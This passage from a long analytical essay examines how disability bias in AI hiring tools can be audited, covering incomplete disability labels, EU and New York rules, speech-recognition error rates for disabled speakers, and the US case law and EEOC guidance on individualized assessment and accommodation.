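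An auditor could instead accept the incomplete labels and correct for them. Suppose outside data show that about 200 of the applicants are disabled, so only a quarter disclosed. The simplest correction multiplies the disclosed numbers by four, which gives 88 selected out of 200. That leaves 372 selected out of 800 non-disabled applicants, and a ratio of 0.44 ÷ 0.465, or 0.95. The correction fails because it is valid only if successful and unsuccessful applicants disclose equally often. In the example, 37 percent of the disabled applicants the employer selected had disclosed (22 of 60), compared with 20 percent of those it rejected (28 of 140).

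Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, derived a general formula for this kind of error. They studied race and ethnicity in health care, where analysts often estimate a patient's group from surname and neighbourhood, but the algebra works for any group. For a selection rate it becomes:

recorded rate − true rate = [(1 − *R*) × *S* × *e*₁ − *R* × (1 − *S*) × *e*₀] ÷ *q*

Here *R* is the group's recorded selection rate (0.44), *S* is the rate for all applicants (0.46), and *q* is the group's true share of applicants (0.20). The average error in the labels is *e*₁ among selected applicants and *e*₀ among rejected ones. Of the 460 selected applicants, 38 have an unrecorded disability, so *e*₁ is −38/460, or −0.083. Of the 540 rejected, 112 do, so *e*₀ is −112/540, or −0.207. The formula gives an error of 0.14, the difference between the group's recorded selection rate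 of 44 percent and its true rate of 30 percent.

A real auditor doesn't know *e*₁ or *e*₀. Wastvedt and colleagues recommend trying a range of plausible values and reporting the range of results, allowing for sampling error. For race, analysts can estimate the labels from census data on surnames and neighbourhoods. Disability has no comparable source, and the data on disclosure are too limited to show which values are plausible.

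The auditor can also calculate bounds without assuming anything about who stayed silent. If the employer rejected all 150 silent disabled applicants, the ratio would be (22/200) ÷ (438/800), or 0.20. If it selected all of them, the ratio would be (172/200) ÷ (288/800), or 2.39. The data are therefore compatible with both severe discrimination against disabled applicants and a strong preference for them. Narrowing the bounds requires an assumption, such as that the silent applicants were selected at no higher a rate than those who disclosed. The ratio then lies between 0.20 and 0.95, so the auditor still cannot tell whether the tool passes.

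An auditor learns more by asking what would have to be true for the tool to pass. The ratio reaches 0.8 only if the employer selected at least 55 of the 150, or about 37 percent. Reporting this threshold shows what information is missing and lets anyone who knows the test judge whether the employer is likely to have met it. The calculation still assumes that the total number of disabled applicants, here 200, is known, which it rarely is.

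Software could infer who is disabled from gaps in a résumé, speech in a recorded interview or signs that an applicant uses a screen reader. This may be unlawful. According to the EEOC, an employer violates the ADA's restrictions if, before making a conditional offer, it administers a tool that could be used to identify an applicant's medical conditions. The violation can occur even if the applicant has no disability. This restriction doesn't cover every question that correlates with a diagnosis. For example, a personality test may include a question about whether an applicant's friends describe her as generally optimistic, even though her answer might be related to depression.

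The EEOC's guidance does not cover an auditor who, solely to check for bias, later guesses from stored applications which applicants have disabilities. The Department of Labor's view that an employer's purpose makes no difference counts against this practice, although here nobody has asked the applicant anything. The guesses would be least reliable for conditions that leave no trace in the data, and they would create a record of something people had chosen to keep private.

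The U.S. Department of Labor thinks contractors can look for barriers without recording who is disabled. They can make sure that hiring platforms work with screen readers, and remove requirements such as lifting or driving from jobs that don't need them. Some commenters objected that ending data collection would conceal discrimination. The Department is right about barriers that someone can find by examining the test, but the objection is stronger for barriers that nobody suspects. If a question about optimism lowers the scores of people with depression, the test will still look accessible, and comparing outcomes may be the best way to discover the problem.

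### Rules in New York and Europe

New York City's Local Law 144 avoids these difficulties by leaving disability out of its bias audits. The audits use the sex and race categories that larger employers already use to report their workforces to the federal government. The city could not simply add disability as a category. The audits compare how applicants fare, so employers would need to know which applicants are disabled, and the ADA forbids them to ask at that stage.

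The European Union permits more. Its data protection law gives special protection to health data, which usually include information about disability. But the AI Act of 2024 allowed providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to process such data when testing high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, for bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) put this permission in a new Article 4a and extended it to systems that are not high-risk and to deployers, such as employers who use the tools, on the grounds that bias can also arise from what deployers do. The regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

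The text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, allows the processing only where it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An organisation must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits restrict re-use, and strong security and privacy measures protect the data.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
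- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data.

The extension to deployers and other systems does not require anyone to test for bias. Providers of high-risk systems must do so, but the same reform postponed that duty for stand-alone hiring tools from August 2026 to December 2027. The permission already applies so that providers can prepare.

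The European Disability Forum (EDF), a federation of disabled people's organisations, opposed the change while it was still a proposal. EDF (2026) objects that organisations can use disability data without consent and will largely decide for themselves when they need to. It fears that they will re-use the data for other purposes, and that people with atypical speech, for example, will provide valuable recordings without control or payment. The EU's data protection authorities were less opposed, but asked in January 2026 that the processing remain strictly necessary and clearly limited in scope, the National Law Review reports. The final text keeps the strict necessity test, but the organisation that wants the data is the first to judge whether it meets that test, so EDF's worry about self-policing still applies.

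Article 4a also does little about applicants who do not disclose a disability. It lets an employer use disability data without consent, but it cannot make an applicant provide it. It helps most where an organisation already holds the data, perhaps from requests for adjustments, and those records have the same selective gaps as those in the worked example. The ban on access by other parties makes small groups harder to study, because ten employers who use the same test could not send their disability records to the vendor for a joint analysis. The vendor would have to collect the data itself.

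British law contains a similar conflict. Binns and Kirkham (2021) point out in *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* that data protection law may restrict the use of disability status in an automated decision when equality law in practice requires it, since an organisation cannot adjust for a disability it ignores. They also note that a claimant may use statistics to prove indirect discrimination, the counterpart of disparate impact, but does not have to. A disabled applicant can therefore bring a claim even if the employer has never recorded who else was disabled.

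## Why scores from an inaccessible test mislead the metrics

Even if every disabled applicant disclosed their disability and each subgroup had thousands of members, an auditor could calculate any group fairness metric precisely and still get a badly wrong result. The metrics treat the test and the working conditions as fixed. An accommodation changes one or both, and the employer's data don't show what would have happened with it.

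### Two kinds of error

The memory game and the distraction test fail in different ways. The game mismeasures the blind applicant's memory. Psychologists call a test valid to the extent that it measures what it is meant to measure. The game may be valid for most sighted players, but not for her.

The distraction test may measure the applicant with post-traumatic stress disorder correctly, but it predicts his work under the wrong conditions. The EEOC attributes this error to some tests being designed to identify candidates who resemble the employer's most successful employees, most of whom work under the employer's typical conditions.

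Both errors can be written in the same notation. Let X be an applicant's test result, and let Y be 1 if the applicant can perform the essential functions of the job and 0 otherwise. Each has two versions, one under standard conditions and one with whatever changes the person needs and the employer must provide. A typical hiring tool estimates:

P(Y(standard) = 1 | X(standard))

The employer needs to know:

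P(Y(accommodated) = 1 | X(accommodated))

For an applicant who needs no changes, the two are the same. The tool uses the wrong X for the blind applicant and predicts the wrong Y for the applicant with post-traumatic stress disorder. Statisticians call Y(standard) and Y(accommodated) potential outcomes. Both are facts about the same person, but a work record normally shows only the outcome under the conditions in which the person worked.

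The job performance records used to train a tool can also be inaccurate. In another of the EEOC's examples, an employer rates productivity partly by keystrokes per minute, and an employee who dictates to voice recognition software gets a poor rating. A hiring model trained on those ratings would learn from data that wrongly marks a productive worker as unproductive.

### What the records leave out

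Ten disabled people apply for a job. Six can do it with accommodation, and two of those six can also do it under standard conditions. A model trained on past performance selects only those two.

| | Recorded labels, Y(standard) | Labels that matter, Y(accommodated) |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants able to do the job | 2 | 6 |
| Selected among them | 2 | 2 |
| True positive rate | 100% | 33% |
| Able to do the job among the 8 rejected | 0 | 4 |

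The model makes no mistakes on disabled applicants when judged by the recorded labels. Suppose it also identifies 80 percent of the qualified non-disabled applicants, whose labels are mostly right because few of them need changes to the test. An auditor checking equal opportunity would compare 100 percent with 80 percent and conclude that the model favours disabled applicants, but it identifies only 33 percent of the disabled applicants who could do the job.

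A larger sample would not help. With 10,000 disabled applicants in the same proportions, the recorded true positive rate would still be 100 percent, and the auditor would be more confident in it. The auditor also cannot work out the correct rate from the recorded labels. If *k* of the eight rejected applicants could do the job with accommodation, the rate is 2 ÷ (2 + *k*), which ranges from 20 to 100 percent.

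The selection-rate ratio does better here because it doesn't use the labels. If the employer selects half the non-disabled applicants, the ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.50 = 0.4, which would prompt an investigation. But the employer could answer that, according to its records, none of the eight rejected applicants could do the job. Raising the selection rate is also a poor remedy. To reach 50 percent, the employer would have to select three more of the eight, and if it chose them at random, on average only 1.5 of them could do the job, even with accommodation.

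The example gives the auditor more information than real employers have, because they observe the performance only of people they hire. Some of those employees will have had accommodations, and in principle a model could learn from their records. But there may be few of them, and one person's success with a screen reader is weak evidence that another would succeed in a quiet room. Better evidence about Y(accommodated) usually comes from the applicant, who may have done similar work with an accommodation before or could show how she would do it in a short work trial.

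### What validation establishes

Vendors often describe their tests as validated. According to the EEOC, this means that evidence meeting certain professional standards shows the test accurately measures or predicts a trait that matters for a specific job. That evidence usually concerns people in general, and a test can be accurate on average but fail completely for a few people.

Suppose 1,000 people take the memory game in a validation study, and 10 of them are blind people with good memories. The game classifies 90 percent of the 990 sighted people correctly and all 10 blind people wrongly, so it is right about 891 people, or 89.1 percent. Misclassifying every blind participant lowers the accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which researchers could easily overlook. If they had tested only the sighted people, they would have reported 90 percent and had no evidence of the problem.

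Employers can't validate a test separately for every applicant, and a well-supported test is better than guesswork, so they have good reason to trust the score of someone who resembles the people in the study. That reasoning doesn't apply to the blind applicant. She was certain to fail before she started, so the employer learns nothing about her memory from her score.

Cases are harder when nobody realises that the general evidence doesn't apply. An applicant with depression may not know that a personality test scores optimism. The EEOC therefore recommends telling applicants in advance which traits a tool measures, how it measures them, and which disabilities might lower the result. It also recommends measuring the necessary ability directly. If a job requires writing reports, an employer can ask applicants to write one. Comparing applicants' personalities with those of successful report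 writers may exclude a good writer whose personality differs from theirs because of a disability.

### Speech recognition

Researchers have measured the first kind of error in some detail for speech recognition. If software scores an interview from a transcript, mistakes in the transcript can lower the score. The standard measure is the word error rate, which adds up the substituted, missing and inserted words and divides by the number of words in the correct transcript. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) gives an example from a speaker with severe dysarthria, a disorder of the muscle control needed for speech. "The misguided souls have lost their way" became "The soldiers have lost." One of the seven words was substituted and three were missing, so the word error rate was 57 percent. Because the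 incorrect sentence is fluent, a reader or a scoring model might not detect the error.

Alsayegh and Masood tested eight commercial systems in September 2025 on recordings of eight people with dysarthria from cerebral palsy or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. *Quantification of Automatic Speech Recognition System Performance* (Zhao, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI on 24 deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers and nine hearing speakers. The table gives averages across the four services for the hearing and deaf speakers, and the range across the eight systems for the speakers with dysarthria.

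| Speakers | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Hearing | 5.0% |
| Deaf or hard of hearing, all | 52.6% |
| Deaf or hard of hearing, high intelligibility | 9.5% |
| Deaf or hard of hearing, medium intelligibility | 46.6% |
| Deaf or hard of hearing, low intelligibility | 85.9% |
| Mild dysarthria | 0.9–7.6% |
| Moderate dysarthria | 17.7–31.6% |
| Severe dysarthria | 51.8–68.8% |

The average of 52.6 percent combines people whose speech the services recognized nearly as accurately as that of hearing speakers with people whose speech they hardly recognized at all. Even a speaker's severity class is a poor guide to their error rate. Averaged over the eight systems, the error rate was 49 percent for one speaker with severe dysarthria and 78 percent for another. That class had only four speakers, so these figures show how widely people can differ but not how common each result is.

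DeVries, Okosi and colleagues (2026), in *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants*, found an even sharper split when 20 deaf and hard-of-hearing people gave spoken commands to Amazon's Alexa. Alexa made no errors for ten people, got every word wrong for two, and had error rates between 0.6 and 31 percent for the other eight. These results may be better than an employer should expect, because short household commands are probably easier to recognise than interview answers, and DeVries and colleagues recruited people who used spoken English or were interested in using speech with voice assistants.

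Speech recognition is improving for people with conditions that affect speech. The Speech Accessibility Project (2026), which collects recordings from them, reports that its first research competition reduced the word error rate on such speech from 18 to 8 percent. Huang (2026), in *What the Speech Accessibility Project teaches us about the future*, compared eight current systems on the project's recordings and found rates from 5.7 to 21.7 percent. Huang is chief technology officer of Zoom, whose system came first. The comparison gives only averages, which could hide speakers like the two whom Alexa never understood. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (2026) reports that voice interfaces still make far more mistakes for people with speech impairments.

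Adapting captioning software to a deaf speaker can substantially reduce its errors. *EvolveCaptions* (Wu and Jain, 2025) describes a system in which hearing people correct the captions during a conversation, the deaf speaker records a few short phrases based on the mistakes, and the software retrains on the recordings. In a preliminary test, four rounds cut the word error rate from 53 to 27 percent. The speaker's ability to answer questions had not changed, so a score based on the first transcript would have partly measured the software. Even with an error rate of 27 percent, a human captioner or written answers might be a better accommodation for an interview.

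Just telling the software about the disability seems to help much less. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) tested two fine-tuned models with correct and incorrect clinical descriptions of the speakers as additional input. The correct descriptions made no meaningful difference for one model and slightly improved the other's results in only two of the conditions tested.

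Accuracy also depends on what the transcript is for. Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, tested 11 models on stuttered speech against two correct transcripts, one with every repetition and one with only the words the speaker intended. The model that came first on the full transcript, with 17 percent errors, came fifth on the intended words, with 27 percent. An employer assessing the content of an answer needs the intended words, because a transcript that keeps each repetition could make a good answer look disorganised. A vendor's accuracy figure is therefore of little use unless the vendor explains which kind of transcript it used.

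### Automated video interviews

Video interviews can add errors of their own. According to *AVI-Personality* (2026), early systems predicted personality traits from measured features such as facial expressions, head movements, speech rate and pitch. Later systems learn directly from the recordings. A stroke can change a candidate's facial expressions, and a stutter can change their speech rate, without affecting their suitability for the job.

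Word error rates don't show how much such differences alter an interview score, and little public evidence does. *The hidden disability bias in AI-powered recruitment* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, recounts a test by the German public broadcaster BR. After a one-minute video interview, a woman's personality score fell by 10 points when she put on glasses and rose by 20 when she put on a headscarf. The example involves one person and one product, and the changes were to her appearance, but it shows that a score can respond to something that has no bearing on personality.

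For *Surveilling Suitability*, Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues (2026) spoke to 19 disabled people in the United States about these interviews. All had looked for work in the previous three years, and nine had taken an AI interview. Eleven took part in five focus groups, and eight spoke to the researchers individually. Participants first discussed their experiences of hiring. The researchers then showed them a vendor's marketing video and explained, step by step, how such tools measure faces and voices and turn the measurements into scores.

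Kameswaran and colleagues report four main findings:

- Participants thought the tools rewarded a narrow idea of a good candidate. One expected to lose points for autistic traits such as avoiding eye contact, and some described the strain of hiding their disabilities.
- They felt that the employer learned about them while they learned little in return. In an ordinary interview they could see how the interviewer reacted, ask for clarification and judge whether the workplace would accommodate them.
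- They felt they had less control, especially over whether and when to disclose a disability.
- They worried about privacy, including what employers would do with the recordings and whether software would infer a disability without their consent.

Some also saw advantages, such as choosing the time and answering from an accessible home. But the participants' accounts suggest how a fixed format can produce a wrong score. One participant with dyslexia found it hard to give polished answers within a strict time limit. In an earlier interview, a human employer had sent her the questions in advance, left five minutes between them and allowed breaks. Another participant sometimes has "brain fog" and needs to ask what a question means, which a recorded prompt doesn't allow. Both describe a difference between X(standard) and X(accommodated) that the employer would never see in its data.

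Kameswaran and colleagues did not measure scores, so their study cannot show how large that difference is. None of the participants who had taken AI interviews had succeeded in them, but the study had no comparison group of non-disabled applicants, many of whom also fail. Ten participants had never taken an AI interview, and their views depended partly on how the researchers described the technology. The researchers recruited participants through online communities, advocacy groups, personal contacts and referrals, and none listed deafness among their disabilities. The study is better evidence of which barriers to test for than of how often those barriers keep someone from getting a job.

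### Are accommodated scores comparable?

An employer may reasonably wonder whether it can compare the scores of two applicants if one had 60 minutes for a test and the other had 90. In a hypothetical example, three applicants take a test of 60 questions, which they must answer in order. Each knows the answers to 80 percent of the questions but works at a different speed.

| Applicant | Minutes per question | Correct in 60 minutes | Correct with time to finish |
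|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, no disability | 1.0 | 48 | 48, after 60 minutes |
| Ben, types slowly because of a disability | 1.5 | 32 | 48, after 90 minutes |
| Cara, types slowly, no disability | 1.2 | 40 | 48, after 72 minutes |

If the test is meant to measure knowledge, the scores after 60 minutes are not comparable, although the conditions were identical. Giving Ben 90 minutes makes his score comparable with Ana's. Cara's score is still too low, and she can reasonably complain about the time limit, but taking away Ben's extra time would not make her score more accurate.

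Research on extended time, most of it in education, finds many people like Cara. *Test Accommodations for Students With Disabilities* (Sireci, Scarpati and Li, 2005) reviewed earlier studies and found that extra time tended to raise scores for students with and without disabilities, but generally raised them more for disabled students. We would expect that larger gain if the time limit was a greater barrier for them. The gain for other students suggests that many tests partly measure speed, and an employer who doesn't need speed could give everyone more time.

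Extra time could also overcorrect. Studies by the Law School Admission Council, which runs the main US law school admission test, found that people who took the test with extra time tended to earn lower first-year grades than their scores predicted. The extra time may have inflated their scores. But grades also depend on exam conditions, and law school exams are often timed. If some students had less help in those exams than in the admission test, their grades would understate what they could do with accommodation. The gap between scores and grades is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

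Some jobs require speed. An emergency dispatcher has to record information quickly, so an untimed test would miss an essential part of the job. But the employer should measure speed under the conditions in which the person would work. If Ben would dictate his notes on the job, the employer should time his dictation, because his typing speed wouldn't show how quickly he could do the work.

Other accommodations replace the test altogether, for example with a spoken version. Testing organisations can put two versions of a test on a common scale by giving them to large numbers of people, but an employer with three candidates taking the spoken version cannot. The employer can instead decide what level of knowledge the job requires and judge whether each candidate has reached it, which avoids relying on small differences in rank. How the spoken and typed scores compare will remain somewhat uncertain,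 but an employer who refuses the spoken version for that reason is left with a typed score it already knows is wrong for this applicant.

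## How the law judges a decision about one disabled person

When a test works for nearly everyone but is wrong for one applicant, employers often want to keep it. Title I of the ADA, which covers employers with 15 or more employees, limits when they can keep it. A court hearing a claim about a selection criterion asks a series of questions, mostly about the rejected applicant.

### The questions in order

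The ADA prohibits a criterion that screens out, or tends to screen out, "an individual with a disability" unless the employer can justify it. This applies even if the criterion does not affect a whole class of disabled people. A note to the EEOC's 2022 guidance explains what each side must prove. The table applies the test to the blind applicant and the memory game.

| Question | Who must prove it | The blind applicant |
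|---|---|---|
| Did the criterion screen her out because of a disability? | Applicant | Yes, because she could not see the game |
| Can she perform the essential functions, with accommodation if the law requires it? | Applicant | Yes, if she has a good memory and the job doesn't require sight |
| Is the criterion, as the employer applied it, job-related and consistent with business necessity? | Employer | A good memory may be necessary, but a visual game is only one way to test it |
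| Could a reasonable accommodation have met the employer's need? | Employer, who must show that none could | Probably, since a spoken memory test would do |
| If the criterion concerns safety, does she pose a significant risk that accommodation cannot remove? | Usually the employer | Safety is not in dispute |

The applicant can win without a selection-rate ratio, and a good ratio doesn't answer any of the questions for the employer.

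This duty overlaps with employers' duties to provide reasonable accommodation and to choose tests that measure the skills they are supposed to measure. The Department of Justice explains that a test should not reflect an applicant's impaired sensory, manual or speaking skills unless the employer is trying to measure those skills. A typing test is therefore acceptable for a typist but suspect as a test of an accountant's tax knowledge.

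### When one person's evidence is enough

Courts accepted proof about a single person before Congress passed the ADA. *Stutts v. Freeman* (1983), a federal appeals case under the Rehabilitation Act, concerned a labourer with dyslexia at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned power company. Joseph Stutts applied to train as a heavy equipment operator, and the TVA rejected him because he scored low on a written aptitude test. Evaluations that did not depend on his reading indicated that he could do the work. The TVA argued that the test was a good predictor in general and that it had tried and failed to get him an oral version. The court held that an employer who relies on a test that cannot accurately reflect a disabled person's abilities has not shown that accommodation is impossible. Stutts did not have to show how other people with dyslexia had scored.

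Some courts have applied the same reasoning to the ADA. In *Gonzales v. City of New Braunfels* (1999), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit wrote that a plaintiff can show an adverse impact on himself instead of on an entire group. Other judges still ask for statistics, especially when a plaintiff calls the claim "disparate impact" and the judges apply the method they use in race and sex cases. The statute refers to "an individual," which is a strong argument against requiring statistics in every case.

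Statistics are most useful when the link between the disability and the result is uncertain. They aren't needed to explain why a blind person failed a visual game, but they can help when an applicant with depression fails a personality test that includes questions about optimism. Suppose 40 percent of applicants without depression fail the test and 60 percent of those with it do. If the two groups are otherwise alike, and depression never helps anyone pass, about 40 of every 60 failures among people with depression would have happened anyway. Depression explains the other 20, so the chance that it explains this applicant's failure is one in three. Civil courts usually require a fact to be more likely than not. The applicant could meet that standard on these statistics alone only if more than 80 percent of people with depression failed.

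Evidence about her own test could be much stronger. If the vendor rescored it without the optimism questions and she passed, she would have good evidence that those questions kept her from getting the job, whatever happened to other people with depression. She would need the vendor's cooperation or a court order to find out.

A plaintiff also has to bring the right kind of claim. Joel Hernandez, the plaintiff in *Raytheon v. Hernandez* (2003), resigned from a company after testing positive for cocaine. More than two years later, he applied to return and said he had recovered. The company rejected him under a policy against rehiring people who left because of misconduct. An appeals court ruled that the policy was unlawful as applied to recovered addicts, but the Supreme Court set that decision aside. Hernandez had claimed intentional discrimination, known as disparate treatment, and had raised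 disparate impact too late. A neutral policy defeats a disparate treatment claim if it was the real reason for the rejection.

The Supreme Court confirmed that the ADA allows both kinds of claim, so the decision does not protect every neutral rule. Under the decision, someone rejected by a chatbot for an employment gap should challenge the gap rule itself as a criterion that screens out disabled people. If she argues only that the employer meant to exclude her because of her disability, the employer can answer that the software rejects everyone with a gap.

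### What the employer must justify

In *Bates v. UPS* (2007), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled that an employer cannot win on the second question by treating its own criterion as part of the job. A company that requires drivers to pass a hearing test, for example, cannot call a deaf driver unqualified just because he cannot pass it.

UPS required all its delivery van drivers to meet a federal hearing standard that the government imposed only on drivers of heavier vehicles. A class of deaf employees who wanted to drive the lighter vehicles challenged the requirement. The court held that they had to show they could perform the essential function of driving safely, but not that they could pass the hearing test. UPS had to prove the connection between hearing and safe driving because it relied on that connection to exclude them.

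*Bates* was only a partial victory for the drivers. The court abandoned an earlier, stricter rule that would have required UPS to show either that substantially all deaf drivers were unsafe or that it had no practical way to test them individually, and it sent the case back to the trial court. An employer can therefore sometimes defend a general standard without testing each person who fails it, but it needs evidence that the standard measures the ability to do the job and serves a real business need.

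The drivers did not need statistics to show exclusion, because a rule that requires hearing excludes deaf people by its terms. A machine-learning model rarely excludes people so explicitly. If it gives a low score to someone who speaks slowly, neither side may know how much that lowered the score. The employer may find it just as hard to explain why slow speech should count against an applicant, and at that stage the employer bears the burden.

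### Changing a rule for one person

An employer may object that an accommodation gives one person an exemption that others don't get. The Supreme Court considered this objection in *US Airways v. Barnett* (2002). Robert Barnett hurt his back handling cargo and moved to a less demanding mailroom job. The airline's seniority system later allowed workers with more years of service to claim that job. Barnett asked to keep it as an accommodation, and the airline refused.

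US Airways argued that the ADA never requires an exception to a neutral rule. The Court disagreed, because almost any accommodation conflicts with some neutral rule. Under the airline's reading, a rule about the length of breaks would be enough to deny a worker extra time for medical visits. But the Court also held that an accommodation is not ordinarily reasonable if it overrides a seniority system, because other workers rely on that system for consistent treatment. Barnett could still try to show special circumstances, such as a system with so many exceptions that one more would make little difference.

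*Barnett* also requires the employee to show first that an accommodation seems reasonable in ordinary cases. The employer can then show that it would cause undue hardship in the particular case. An alternative test format will usually meet the first requirement easily, because other applicants have no settled expectation that everyone will take the same version.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *PGA Tour, Inc., Petitioner v. Casey Martin* (2001) shows how a court decides whether an exception defeats the purpose of a rule. Martin was a professional golfer with a circulatory disorder. Walking a course caused him severe pain and risked blood clots and a broken leg. The PGA Tour, which organises professional tournaments, required players to walk. It refused to let him use a cart in the last stage of qualifying and would not review his medical records.

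Martin sued under Title III of the ADA, which covers businesses open to the public. A business must make a reasonable change that a disabled person needs, unless the change would fundamentally alter what the business offers. The Tour argued that the rule was meant to tire players, that fatigue can add a stroke to a golfer's score, and that competition at the highest level requires identical rules for all players. Arnold Palmer and Jack Nicklaus, two of the most successful golfers in history, testified that fatigue can be critical. They offered no opinion on whether a cart would give Martin an advantage.

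The trial judge considered that question and found that it would not. Even with a cart, Martin had to walk more than a mile during a round, and coping with his disability tired him more than walking the whole course tired his competitors. Letting him ride did not defeat the rule's purpose, since he would still be at least as tired as everyone else. An expert also calculated that walking the course used only about 500 calories over five hours. The Supreme Court accepted these findings and ruled for Martin, seven to two.

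The majority held that "an individualized inquiry must be made" into three things: whether the change is reasonable, whether this person needs it, and whether it would fundamentally alter the activity. A golfer who found walking uncomfortable but could manage it might not meet the second requirement, although a cart would be just as reasonable for him. The majority also said a change might fundamentally alter the game in two ways. It could alter something essential, such as by doubling the width of the hole, even if it applied to every player. A smaller change could also do so if it gave a disabled player an advantage as well as access.

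Justice Antonin Scalia objected in dissent that the rules of a game are arbitrary, so a court cannot tell which of them are essential. This is a serious problem for golf, but less so for most jobs, where requirements serve some further purpose. An employer can explain why it wants people with good memories, and a court can judge whether a spoken test would identify them.

The administrative burden of evaluating requests is a better objection. In another golfer's case, a different appeals court had refused a cart partly for that reason. The U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged the burden but expected elite golf to produce only a handful of requests. A large employer with hundreds of thousands of applicants could receive many more. But it would also have more resources to handle them, and the ADA excuses it from providing an accommodation only if doing so would impose undue hardship.

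### How the employer finds out what to change

The employer usually learns what an applicant needs by talking to her. The Department of Justice describes an informal process, which employment lawyers call the interactive process, in which the two clarify her needs and identify an accommodation. In a typical case, the employer and applicant work out what the test or job requires, what limitation causes the difficulty, and which changes would overcome it. The applicant is entitled to an effective accommodation, but if several would work, the employer can choose among them.

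According to the EEOC, an applicant has requested a reasonable accommodation if she tells the employer that a medical condition may make a test difficult or lower her result. She doesn't have to mention the ADA or use the phrase "reasonable accommodation". The employer must respond promptly, and it may ask for medical documents if her disability and her need for an accommodation are not obvious or already known. If it cannot make the test accessible, it must consider another way to assess the same ability, unless that would cause undue hardship.

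Hiring software can interrupt this process because applicants may deal only with a vendor's website, and a request sent there might never reach the employer. In the EEOC's view, the employer would probably still be responsible if the vendor administered the test on the employer's behalf, even if nobody at the employer knew about the request. *Mobley v. Workday*, a suit over applicant-screening software, has brought the separate question of whether a vendor can itself be liable before the courts.

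An applicant must know what a tool measures before she can ask for a change. The EEOC therefore advises employers to train staff to recognise requests to retake a test in another format, including those made after a poor result. An applicant generally has 180 days from the alleged violation to file a charge with the EEOC, or 300 if a state or local discrimination law also covers the employer. If she never learns why the software rejected her, she may miss the deadline.

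### Safety and the facts about this person

Employers have the strongest reason to rely on generalisations when safety is at stake, because a mistake could injure someone. In the leading case, *School Bd. of Nassau County, Fla. v. Arline* (1987), a Florida school board dismissed Gene Arline, an elementary school teacher, after her third relapse of tuberculosis in two years. She sued under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which prohibits disability discrimination in programs that receive federal money. Justice William Brennan wrote the Supreme Court's opinion.

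The school board argued that it had dismissed her because she might infect others, and that this was not disability discrimination. The Court replied that the danger to others and her own impairment came from the same disease, so an employer could not separate them to justify its decision. Chief Justice William Rehnquist disagreed. He thought Congress should have clearly extended the law to contagiousness before imposing the duty on schools as a condition of federal money.

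The majority's view did not give Arline a right to her job. She also had to be qualified, and a teacher with active, contagious tuberculosis would not be qualified to work in a classroom of young children unless an accommodation removed the risk. The Court adopted four factors that the American Medical Association had proposed for judging the risk:

- how the disease spreads
- how long the person remains infectious
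- how severe the harm to others could be
- how likely the person is to transmit the disease and cause harm

Brennan added that courts should normally defer to the reasonable medical judgments of public health officials, and then consider whether the employer could reasonably accommodate the employee. The trial court had not established whether Arline was contagious when the board dismissed her, how long any danger would last, or whether the board could have reasonably accommodated her. The Supreme Court therefore sent the case back, and in 1988 the trial court found that she had been qualified to teach.

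An individualized assessment can still use statistics. Doctors learn how tuberculosis spreads by studying many patients, and the fourth factor is a probability. The difference lies in how much the employer takes into account about the person in front of it. The school board's reasoning relied on something like:

P(infects a pupil | has had repeated tuberculosis)

The Court wanted a judgment closer to:

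P(infects a pupil | current test results, treatment, duties and possible accommodations)

The two probabilities could be very different for a teacher whose treatment had worked.

The ADA has a similar safety defence, which lets an employer reject someone who poses a "direct threat", meaning a significant risk to health or safety that reasonable accommodation cannot eliminate. The EEOC's regulations require an individualized assessment of the person's present ability to do the job safely, based on current medical knowledge or the best available objective evidence. In *Chevron v. Echazabal* (2002), which concerned a refinery worker with a liver condition, the Supreme Court held that the threat can be to the worker's own health.

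Suppose a delivery company offers jobs on condition that applicants pass a medical check, then uses a model to predict accidents from their medical records. The model gives everyone with epilepsy the same high risk score. If the company withdraws an offer because of that score alone, it has not made the assessment the direct-threat defence requires. The company would need to know when this applicant last had a seizure, how well treatment controls the condition and how much driving the job involves.

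Employers can sometimes avoid this requirement by adopting a general safety rule. Exxon barred employees who had been treated for substance abuse from certain jobs where an error could be disastrous. In *EEOC v. Exxon* (2000), the Fifth Circuit held that the company could defend the rule as a business necessity and did not have to prove that each employee was a direct threat. The court reasoned that the direct-threat test applies when an employer judges a particular worker's risk without such a rule. *Bates* also allowed business necessity as a defence for safety standards that apply to everyone.

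An employer that judges one worker dangerous needs evidence about that worker, while an employer that excludes a whole category of workers may be able to rely on evidence about the category. The second employer must still show that its rule is necessary and that accommodation would not solve the problem, but it may never have to examine the person it excludes. Someone defending a model's risk cut-off would therefore have good reason to present it as a general safety rule.

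### The EEOC's guidance on algorithms

In May 2022, the EEOC issued guidance applying this law to software. The agency warned that a "bias-free" tool may still screen people out. That follows from the first question in the test, which concerns what the tool did to the individual applicant.

The guidance's three best-known examples fail at different points in the legal test. An employer whose chatbot rejects people with gaps in employment would have to show that the job really requires an unbroken work history. An employer that uses the memory game would have to explain why it could not test memory another way. An employer defending the distraction test could plausibly argue that the job requires concentration but still lose, because a quiet workstation might let the applicant concentrate. The EEOC notes that some people who test badly because of a medical condition could do the job well without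 an accommodation.

An employer cannot defend against these claims by showing that it followed the Uniform Guidelines, because the guidelines do not apply to disability discrimination, according to the EEOC's interpretive appendix to its ADA regulations. A validation study can still help show that a test is job-related, although the TVA's argument that its test was generally accurate failed in *Stutts*.

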